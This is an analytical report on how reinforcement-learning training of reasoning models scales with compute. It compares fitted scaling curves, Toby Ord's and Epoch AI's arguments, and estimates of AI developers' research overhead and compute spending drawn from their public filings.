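This test is easier than it sounds because, according to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 chip-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 percentage points to the pass rate, whatever the starting point. Three repetitions of one recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points. The run with Llama 4 Scout was a better test because the researchers predicted its score at 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000, when the curve still had up to 6 points left to climb.

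The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the first half of the largest run implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 whether the fit started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 chip-hours.

A curve can predict a training run only if the run stays stable. The recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 chip-hours, as too many attempts reached the length limit before finishing. In the standard setup, training usually broke down once 10–15% of attempts were cut off.

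A developer planning a run ten or a hundred times larger than its experiments needs longer-range predictions. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its predictions at ten times the compute of the runs used to fit them, then in a single run at a hundred times. One run can show whether a model reaches the predicted score, but not whether other settings would have done better with the same compute.

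### A power law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They ran reinforcement learning on 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family and measured L, the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model gets wrong:

log L = −k × log C + E

Here C is compute in FLOP, E is a constant for each model, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the errors by 10⁻ᵏ. Larger models learn more efficiently, but only up to a limit:

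k = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

N is the number of weights, K_max is the upper limit of k, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit. One of the fits for Qwen2.5's base models gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. With these values, k is 0.114 for the model with 72 billion weights, so a tenfold increase in compute removes 23% of its errors. The same increase removes 10% of the errors for a model with 7 billion weights, and would remove only 27% for an infinitely large one.

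At these rates, halving the errors of the 72-billion-weight model takes about 430 times as much compute. A developer could reach that in less than a year if its compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every four months, but would need more than four years if it grew fourfold a year.

A power law of this form has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to contradict ScaleRL. But the two studies may have measured different parts of the same kind of curve. Tan and colleagues note that their curves look S-shaped, and in an appendix they fit a formula in which more training can't push the error rate below a minimum. An S-shaped curve is steepest near the middle, so extending a straight line from there overstates the gains from later compute.

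The improvement also depends on the base model. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but a tenfold increase removed only about 16% of the 70-billion-weight model's errors.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and steps

A developer with ten times the compute can train for ten times as many steps, use more problems in each step, or make more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared these options in experiments that used about 120,000 chip-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They counted compute in attempts:

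total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the base model solved in 30–60% of its attempts, it levelled off at about 512, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further improvement. On hard problems, which the base model solved at most once in 16 attempts, it levelled off earlier, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved and so learned nothing from.

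More attempts help partly because training on one problem can make a model worse at another. Even on the easy set, the model ended training with a pass rate near zero on some problems it had often solved at the start. With more attempts per problem, the gains were spread more evenly across problems.

Khatri and colleagues found that varying the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the batch size fixed, hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range and found that runs with few attempts per problem improve quickly but level off early. A developer that only trains for longer may therefore reach a plateau it could have avoided by using the same compute differently. A curve measured at one fixed setting understates how much improvement a larger, well-planned compute budget can produce.

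### From small open models to leading ones

Leading models probably also show the diminishing returns found in these studies, but the exact numbers probably don't carry over. The slopes differ between two model families of similar size, and the ceilings change with answer length and batch size. The numbers also differ between subjects. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming together. In mathematics, reaching 90% of the available gain took about 8 times as much compute as reaching 10%, while in programming it took about 56 times as much.

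The leading developers also train at a much larger scale. If half of the estimated 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 went to reinforcement learning, that training used more than a thousand times as many chip-hours as the largest ScaleRL run, although on slower chips. Tan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while DeepSeek had let R1-Zero write up to 65,536. All three studies used self-contained problems, mostly in mathematics. Leading developers also train models to use tools on long tasks, and Khatri and colleagues leave such training to future work.

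As its budget grows, a leading developer can also add new problems, allow longer answers and switch to a better base model, each of which can raise the ceiling. The small studies show what happens without these changes and give some idea of how much several of them help.

### The information in a grade

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reasoning training is a very inefficient use of compute. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information each training stage provides for a model to learn from. He measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

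In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. With about 100,000 possible tokens, the correct one provides at most about 16 bits of information. Once the model has learned to predict text well, this falls to about 3 bits, because the next token is usually fairly predictable.

In reasoning training, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets one grade. A grade of right or wrong provides at most 1 bit of information, and only if the model succeeds half the time. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, such a grade provides 0.08 bits on average. Ord therefore estimates less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt uses about a million tokens, which makes the gap about a hundred times wider.

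Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A model learns little of value from much of the text on the internet, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. Graders that give credit for partial success could also provide more than one bit of information.

The argument has another gap, because a constant disadvantage doesn't make returns diminish faster. If reasoning training always needed 30,000 times as much compute to teach the same thing, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training, for example because answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps.

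Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information affects the breadth of models' skills more than their depth. He expects reasoning training to produce strong skills in the areas that developers choose, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came from pre-training. Tan and colleagues' results fit this. Their models improved on several mathematics tests that they hadn't been trained on, but barely improved in programming and science, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. However, those models were trained only on mathematics. A developer can train a model on many subjects at once, but has to build problems for each.

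### Reading slopes off OpenAI's charts

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) examines published results, starting with two graphs from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise as compute increases a hundredfold. The extra compute goes to reasoning training in one graph and to inference, where the model writes longer answers, in the other.

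The score rises from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times more inference, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. It rises from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times more training, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The slope for training is roughly half as steep, so the same gain needs about twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord concludes that 10,000 times more training does as much as 100 times more inference. His rounded readings give about 4,300 instead of 10,000, because such factors are sensitive to small differences in slope.

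He then checks this against the chart from the o3 announcement. Over a 10,000-fold increase in training, from an early version of o1 to the final o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. He also compares the finished models. o3 received ten times as much training as o1 and needs about a third as many tokens for the same score, as his rule predicts. The step from o3 to GPT-5 looks similar on programming and science tests, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much reasoning training GPT-5 received, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

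The same chart looks more favourable to training when progress is measured by errors. The error rate falls from 74% to 12% over four orders of magnitude of compute, so each tenfold increase removes about 37% of the errors. That is more than Tan and colleagues' formula allows even for an infinitely large Qwen2.5 model. The gains also continue over a much wider range of compute than in the largest ScaleRL run on the smaller model, which went from 10% to 90% of its available gain with about 13 times as much compute. OpenAI may have raised the ceiling on performance between runs by changing the model, the problems and the length of answers.

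Ord estimates how much reasoning training would have to grow to match the improvement from a full GPT generation, or a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Earlier estimates suggest that a thousandfold increase in inference gives about the same improvement. If reasoning training needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would have to grow a millionfold.

Ord thinks developers had already achieved an increase of about that size by November 2025, and that it had at most doubled the total cost of training. But once reasoning training costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. He therefore expected perhaps one or two more tenfold increases beyond GPT-5 before further growth became expensive.

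Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too limited to support strong conclusions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts contain few points, and the slopes may depend on details that outsiders can't see. But Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on the axis, which confirms the hundredfold range. His evidence still consists of a few curves from one company, mostly on one kind of test.

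Epoch AI also argues that methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. When reasoning training was only a small part of the total cost, OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, scores rose more than twice as steeply under ScaleRL as under GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that the choice of method can change how steeply scores rise, but not that OpenAI's method has improved by this much.

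If better methods doubled the slope of reasoning training to match that of inference, a gain equivalent to a GPT generation would take a thousandfold increase in training compute instead of the millionfold increase Ord estimates. At fourfold growth a year, this would take 5 years instead of 10. Ord's calculation supports the view that compute growth limits the gains from reasoning training, but it can't establish by how much.

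### Longer answers and their price

Ord also argues that reasoning training improves scores largely by teaching models to make use of longer answers. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, which he assumes to be its base model. At the same answer length, the newer model does only slightly better. Most of its advantage comes from its ability to make use of answers about 30 times as long.

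Developers pay for training once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. In Ord's illustration, early reasoning training added about 1% to the cost of training a model, but using its best capabilities cost 30 times as much as before.

His figures also show when further training saves money. Suppose a developer multiplies reasoning training by ten and uses the new model only to match the old one's performance, with a third of the tokens. If the total cost of training rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, the extra training saves money once serving the old model would have cost more than about 13% of what the developer spent on training it. If reasoning training already cost as much as pre-training before the increase, the threshold is almost seven times the old model's training cost.

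Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by using more inference, doing so often seems more efficient than training it further. But it doubts that this inference will stay expensive, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. The price falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and use better chips and software.

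In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million that December. Because each token cost more, the total price fell by less than the token count, dropping about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models that learned by imitation, since these tend to be less reliable on other tasks, and that there is probably a limit to how small a capable model can get.

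Falling prices are only a partial answer to Ord's argument. They lower the cost of a fixed level of performance, but he is also concerned with the cost of the best performance available. If the best results each year require ten times as much inference as the year before, their cost stays the same when prices fall tenfold a year and doubles annually when prices fall only fivefold.

Longer answers also increase the compute that reasoning training requires. If attempts become three times as long, the same number of training steps takes about three times as much compute. A developer can therefore use much more compute on this stage without giving the model any more practice.

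### Does reasoning training add new abilities?

Developers can substitute inference for training only on tasks that a less trained model could solve with enough tokens. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference had solved before, such as many of those set by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On such tasks, a developer that can't train more can't compensate with longer answers.

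Epoch AI accepts that models solve these tasks largely by working through more steps, and Ord accepts that training taught them to do so. They disagree mainly about whether future gains will be worth the cost.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that training can do more than make existing skills reliable. On hard problems, more attempts per problem during training mainly increased the number of problems the model solved at least once in four tries. The same kind of improvement appeared with problems that the base model had failed 128 times in a row, although the average score fell. Khatri and colleagues also cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which a model with 1.5 billion weights learned solution strategies beyond its original capabilities through long reinforcement learning.

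However, 128 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for the base model. If the model had a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time. With 512 attempts per problem during training, it would have a 40% chance of at least one success to learn from. Training on right-or-wrong grades needs such successes, so it may make rare successes common without adding any ability the base model lacked.

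On the easy set, more attempts per problem mainly increased the number of problems that the model got right in all four tries. Training only on very hard problems made models much worse at easier ones, though adding some easier problems largely prevented this.

For long tasks, the difference between reliability and new ability matters less in practice. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a task that was impractical to complete through repeated attempts.

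OpenAI could test how far inference can replace training if it still has the early versions of o1. By Ord's rule, the earliest version on the chart should match the final o3 by using a hundred times as many tokens. If its performance stopped improving well before that, the rule would overstate what inference can do, and limits on training compute would matter more than the charts suggest.

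## How much of a developer's compute goes to research instead of the final training run?

The training curves discussed so far relate a model's scores to the compute of a single run. Before starting such a run, a developer has to run experiments on the same chips to find out which data, graders and settings work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's development compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final training runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, the ratios were about four and eight. The effect on progress in reasoning models depends more on whether this ratio is rising than on how high it is.

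### How overhead affects growth

With D for development compute, F for the compute of the final training runs and h for research overhead,

h = D ÷ F, and therefore F = D ÷ h

With $5 billion of development compute and an overhead of 10, $500 million goes to the final runs. If development compute triples the next year and the overhead stays at 10, spending on the final runs also triples, to $1.5 billion.

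If the overhead instead rises from 10 to 15 while development compute triples, the final runs double (3 × 10 ÷ 15 = 2), to $1 billion. After three such years, development compute would be 27 times its starting level, but the final runs would be only 8 times theirs, and the overhead would be about 34. If the overhead rose as fast as development compute, the final runs would stop growing.

A developer can also make its final runs grow faster for a while by cutting its overhead, but the gain is limited. Reducing overhead from 10 to 1, which means giving up all research, would allow a run ten times as large. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year would get the same increase by waiting 20 months.

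### Epoch AI's estimates for three developers

Developers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) brings together estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI estimate is older and, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), relies on media reporting. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how much compute the final runs had taken.

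| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development spending on compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period of that spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Share of final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Implied research overhead | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

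The rest of the money went to experiments and other development work. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training only once.

### From FLOP to dollars

The companies disclosed their spending in money, but the published details of a model only allow an estimate in FLOP. Denain and Wu converted one into the other:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

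They assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and paid between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour for it. For pre-training and for learning from worked examples, they assumed 15–35% utilisation. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. It costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million, nearly five times as much, at 15% and $3.00.

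To see how this uncertainty affects the result, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition used one price and one level of utilisation for all models, on the grounds that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out between models. MiniMax's total bill is disclosed, so it doesn't change with the assumed price. If the company paid $3 an hour instead of roughly $2.10, the middle of the assumed range, its final runs took about 32% of development spending rather than 22.6%.

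Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the article's main text but 1–10% in the appendix, and they don't explain the difference. The geometric means of the two ranges are 10% and about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the lower range. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of a run's cost under the higher range, switching to the lower one would raise the cost of the whole run by about a fifth. If it made up half, the run would cost twice as much and the overhead would be half as high. The choice matters more for newer models, in which reasoning training is a larger part of the run.

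MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu had too little information to calculate its compute, so they estimated a cost of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would account for 12.2% of MiniMax's development spending, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is too low for the company's language models, since the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. If Hailuo's experiments and final runs together took a third of the development budget, which was roughly Hailuo's share of revenue, final runs would account for about 18% of the remaining spending.

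### Matching spending to releases

Companies pay to develop a model before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared spending in each period with the models released in a period of the same length starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025.

The length of this delay matters when spending grows quickly. If a developer's spending triples every year and the real delay is two quarters instead of one, spending on the released models is 24% lower than the figure used in the calculation. OpenAI's 9.6% would become 12.6%. A growing company spends part of its current budget on unreleased models, which makes its overhead look higher than it is.

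Z.ai may be an extreme case. According to Epoch AI's data on company spending, it spent $183 million on research and development compute in the first half of 2025. If that figure and the $216 million for twelve months count the same costs, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the previous six months. Some of the increase probably paid for models released after September 2025, which the comparison leaves out. Z.ai's total also covers fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of research on its own hardware, which partly offsets the effect of leaving out those models.

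MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to the same data, nearly the same amount as Denain and Wu give for twelve months. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the amount covers only nine months, the twelve-month total is higher and the share spent on final runs is lower. Adding a quarter at the average 2025 rate would lower that share from 22.6% to about 17%.

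The general finding can hold despite errors of this size. For final runs to take half of development spending, the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of five for OpenAI, four for Z.ai and just over two for MiniMax. The differences between the companies are much less certain. Because each company has an estimate for only one period, we also can't tell whether overhead is rising at any of them.

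### Why the ratio depends on what one counts

An overhead of 10 in dollars corresponds to a smaller overhead in FLOP, because developers take more care to keep chips busy in a final run. During experiments, chips often sit idle between runs, while researchers debug a program, or after a job fails. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else reached 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but 17.5% of the FLOP. The overhead in FLOP would then be 5.7.

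Dollars or chip-hours are usually better than FLOP for judging whether compute limits progress, since a chip left idle between a researcher's experiments is unavailable for training. An overhead measured in these units must be converted before it can be compared with training compute in FLOP. The conversion changes as reasoning training grows, because reasoning training also runs at low utilisation.

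The split between research and the final run also depends partly on definitions. A developer may use one model to write training material for another. Denain and Wu count the cost of this synthetic data as research, although the released model learns from it directly. If a tenth of OpenAI's development spending went to such data, counting it as part of the final runs would double their share to about 20% and reduce the overhead from 10 to 5. The cost of a large model that a developer never releases but uses to teach a smaller one could also be counted either way.

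These choices do little harm as long as the definition stays the same from year to year. But they can create a false trend if, for example, a developer starts using models to generate much more of its training data and an analyst mistakes this for a rise in experiments.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. Its compute bill is much larger than the three above, and more recent. Tom's Hardware divided the bill by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free access to Claude:

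| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4× |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

Anthropic's spending on development and internal use grew nearly fivefold while its total bill grew less than fourfold. If its overhead stayed the same and internal use grew in proportion, spending on final runs also grew nearly fivefold. If overhead rose by about 30%, spending on final runs grew only about as fast as the total bill. Anthropic can't keep shifting its spending this way for long, because training, research and internal use already take at least 66% of the bill, so their share can grow by half at most.

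The division doesn't separate final runs from experiments, so it doesn't show Anthropic's research overhead. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share as OpenAI's did in 2024, they cost about $570 million in the first half of 2026. At MiniMax's share, they cost about $1.3 billion. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs all its work on a shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

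Anthropic's internal use of Claude further complicates the figure, because employees use it both for research, which is part of making models, and for other office work, which isn't. The distinction is becoming more important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which Claude helps build its successors. Running Claude for that purpose counts as development, even though it uses the same kind of compute as serving a customer.

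Anthropic's prospectus allows a check on earlier estimates of its compute spending. Using reports in The Information, Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research and development and $2.7 billion to inference. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives the actual total as $7.3 billion, so the estimate was 7% too low. This makes the press reports behind the OpenAI estimate somewhat more credible, although the check covers only total spending, and at a different company.

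### What the amended filings add

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to include third-quarter results. Its compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter were $9.9 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). The nine-month total was $18.8 billion, over half of all operating expenses (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, 2026).

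Part of the increase in the third quarter reflects higher prices rather than more computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of the bill was for compute that Anthropic rented at short notice. The company says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, but the press accounts don't give the difference.

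If the premium for short-term compute is 50%, the $9.9 billion buys only as much as $8.2 billion would at long-term prices, or 17% less. The bill was 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, but at constant prices it would have grown about fourfold, assuming Anthropic rented little compute at short notice in 2025. The second-quarter bill also grew fourfold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The Tribune quotes Anthropic as expecting its use of short-term compute to keep increasing in the near term, so its spending may continue to overstate the growth of its compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company plans to replace short-term compute later with cheaper long-term capacity.

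The higher price affects overhead only if it falls unevenly on experiments and final runs. Anthropic rents at short notice when customers' demand exceeds its capacity, so the extra cost could be counted as part of serving customers. It could also be counted as a research cost, because serving those customers displaced research from the cheaper chips. Both methods are defensible because the company assigns all its chips from one pool, but they give different figures for development spending.

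Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report more directly on their compute. It lists compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company. Such reports would show research overhead only if they listed final training runs separately from experiments and used the same definitions every year.

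### Are the experiments wasted?

With an overhead of 10, a developer spends nine dollars on research for every dollar it spends on the final training run. The experiments produce the methods that the final run uses, so that money isn't simply lost. A developer with development compute D could put all of it into one run with its existing methods. Or it could use most of it for research and do a final run of size D ÷ h, where h is the overhead, with methods that are g times as efficient. The smaller run gives the better model if g is greater than h.

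Experiments on reasoning training have sometimes passed this test easily. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 chip-hours in their work on ScaleRL and found, among other things, that the model's final layer needs higher precision. According to their fitted curves, a run without this change would have stayed below a pass rate of 52% even with all 400,000 chip-hours. The standard ScaleRL run would exceed 52% after about 4,500 chip-hours if it started from 25%.

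The benefits of research also last beyond one model. According to Epoch AI's review of 2025, better techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. If a developer with an overhead of 10.4 stopped all research, it could immediately do a run 10.4 times as large, but its methods would fall behind by a factor of three every year. A competitor that had the same compute and continued its research would be ahead after a little over two years. This calculation assumes each company's progress comes from its own experiments. A developer that could read about its competitors' methods or hire their researchers would fall behind more slowly.

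Anthropic seems to consider research a more valuable use of compute than serving more customers now. In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and it says that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could presumably have earned more that year by moving chips from research to customers, even if the additional customers paid less than average. Its choice is evidence of what it expects from research, and those expectations could be wrong. Some of the research may also be necessary just to keep customers from moving to a competitor with a better model.

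Not every experiment is useful. Many of the settings that Khatri and colleagues compared made little difference, and a researcher who had known this in advance could have saved the compute. Failed jobs and idle chips also waste compute. But the average return on research is a poor guide to whether a developer should do more or less of it. That depends on whether the next $100 million would improve the model more if spent on additional experiments or on a longer final run.

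A developer also chooses its overhead, but it has no such control over how many chips the world produces. A high overhead may simply mean that experiments are producing good results. It would limit progress if developers needed more and more experimental compute to get the same improvement. Whether this has happened in research on reasoning models is a separate question.

### Leaders and followers

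If much of a model's cost comes from finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should save most of that cost. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor could in principle reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. Followers should therefore have lower overhead than leaders.

The saving could be substantial. Suppose a leader has an overhead of 10.4, as estimated for OpenAI, and a follower has 4.4, as estimated for MiniMax. With the same development budget, the follower's final runs can be 2.4 times as large as the leader's. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower could do final runs about a quarter the size of the leader's, rather than a tenth.

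The three estimates don't establish that followers save this much. MiniMax's lower overhead fits the prediction, but Z.ai is also a follower and its overhead is close to OpenAI's. If the Hailuo models are excluded, MiniMax's confidence interval includes the figures for both other companies, so MiniMax is no longer clearly different. The estimate for OpenAI is also a year older. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

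Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how followers can save compute. Ideas spread through publications, rumours and researchers who change jobs, and just knowing that something is possible can help. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

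Copying a leader takes time and experiments. A follower has to reconstruct the details the leader kept secret, and then its own training run may take another three months. MiniMax and Z.ai both still spent much more on experiments than on final runs. Leaders can also copy followers, which is easy when the followers publish their models.

Small developers have some reason to take risks that a leader would avoid, since they lose less when a run fails. DeepSeek, for example, invented methods that saved a great deal of compute. But a method that works in a small model may not work in a large one. Other methods save more compute in larger runs, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A developer that can't afford large experiments may therefore underestimate the best ideas. Epoch AI thinks it more likely that leaders find new methods faster than followers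 do.

Training on the output of a leading developer's models probably saves more compute than copying that developer's methods. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that these could have supplied about 100 billion tokens, and says about 4 billion can be enough to train a smaller model on DeepSeek-R1's output. DeepSeek made several such models. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%.

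Epoch AI tentatively concludes that imitating a leader's model can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not tenfold. A leader could limit imitation by no longer selling its best model, or by selling it only to selected customers. A follower's low research overhead also depends on another company having done the research and trained the model it imitates, so it doesn't show that the leader could have managed with less research.

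Imitation also can't fully replace reasoning training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites on this point, argues that to reason well across many environments, a model usually has to learn from its own attempts. If he is right, a follower needs its own environments and large reinforcement learning runs, and must do at least some of the experiments that make such runs work.

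## Is research on reasoning models becoming more expensive?

Research takes most of a developer's development compute, but this overhead slows the growth of the final runs only if it is rising. No public series tracks any leading developer's overhead over several years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the data that a model of AI progress would need. They found estimates of several companies' spending on research compute, but nothing that follows this spending over time.

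Whitfill and Wu (2025) ran into the same gap in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which studies how compute and researchers had combined at four AI companies up to 2024. Their only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. If all of OpenAI's training spending had gone to final runs, its overhead would have been 1.3, not the 10.4 that Epoch AI's estimate implies for the same year. The press report probably counted many other runs as training.

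Experiments can also become more expensive without raising the overhead. If an experiment and the final run both cost four times as much as they did a year ago, the developer can run the same number of experiments at the same overhead. Research costs could slow the growth of final runs only if they rise faster than the cost of the runs.

### Experiments that have to be large

Some methods show their value only near full scale. Whitfill and Wu express the problem as a formula:

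near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ final training compute

Here x measures how far a developer can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, x is 1,000. With an overhead of 10.4, research uses 9.4 times as much compute as the final runs, which is enough for 9,400 such tests.

If larger models behave differently enough that tests must be run at a five-hundredth of full scale, the same compute is enough for only 4,700 tests. To get back to 9,400, the developer would need an overhead of 19.8, and on an unchanged budget its final runs would be about half as large.

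Some evidence suggests that scale matters in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the algorithmic efficiency of pre-training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. A developer that tested only small models would have missed part of that gain. Early results in reasoning training can be misleading in a similar way. In the ScaleRL experiments, longer answers looked worse at first but ended up better.

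Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers can make up for missing compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily companies switch between researchers and compute when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, more research work can largely replace compute, while if it is near 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

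When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two versions of the model lead to opposite conclusions, and the data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, are insufficient to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu also assumed a constant ratio of research to training, which fixed the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

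### Longer attempts

Reasoning models use more tokens per attempt than they used to. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Programming tasks take far more. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that the average attempt at the most advanced training tasks used around 100,000 tokens, and they expected this to reach 500,000 within a year.

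If attempts become five times longer each year while compute grows fourfold, a developer whose models stay the same size can run only 80% as many attempts as the year before. After three years, it can run about half as many as at the start. This reduction applies to final runs as well as experiments, so it doesn't necessarily raise the overhead.

Longer attempts also take more time, and extra chips help little because a model has to write its tokens one after another. *SortedRL* reports that a round of generation can take up to 20 minutes. At that rate, an experiment with 1,000 steps takes two weeks. If attempts were five times as long and the speed per token stayed the same, it would take about ten weeks. A team that needs the result of each experiment to design the next could then run only five a year instead of 26. It could run more experiments in parallel, but it would know less when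 choosing them.

Kourabi and Patel describe a partial remedy in which developers update the weights while long attempts are still running and let those attempts continue with the new weights. This can double the number of updates in a given time.

Tasks that involve running software add to the cost. A model that practises programming needs a separate system for each attempt, so that the code it runs doesn't disturb the others. Graviet, Pesut and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that small savings per attempt add up over a large training run.

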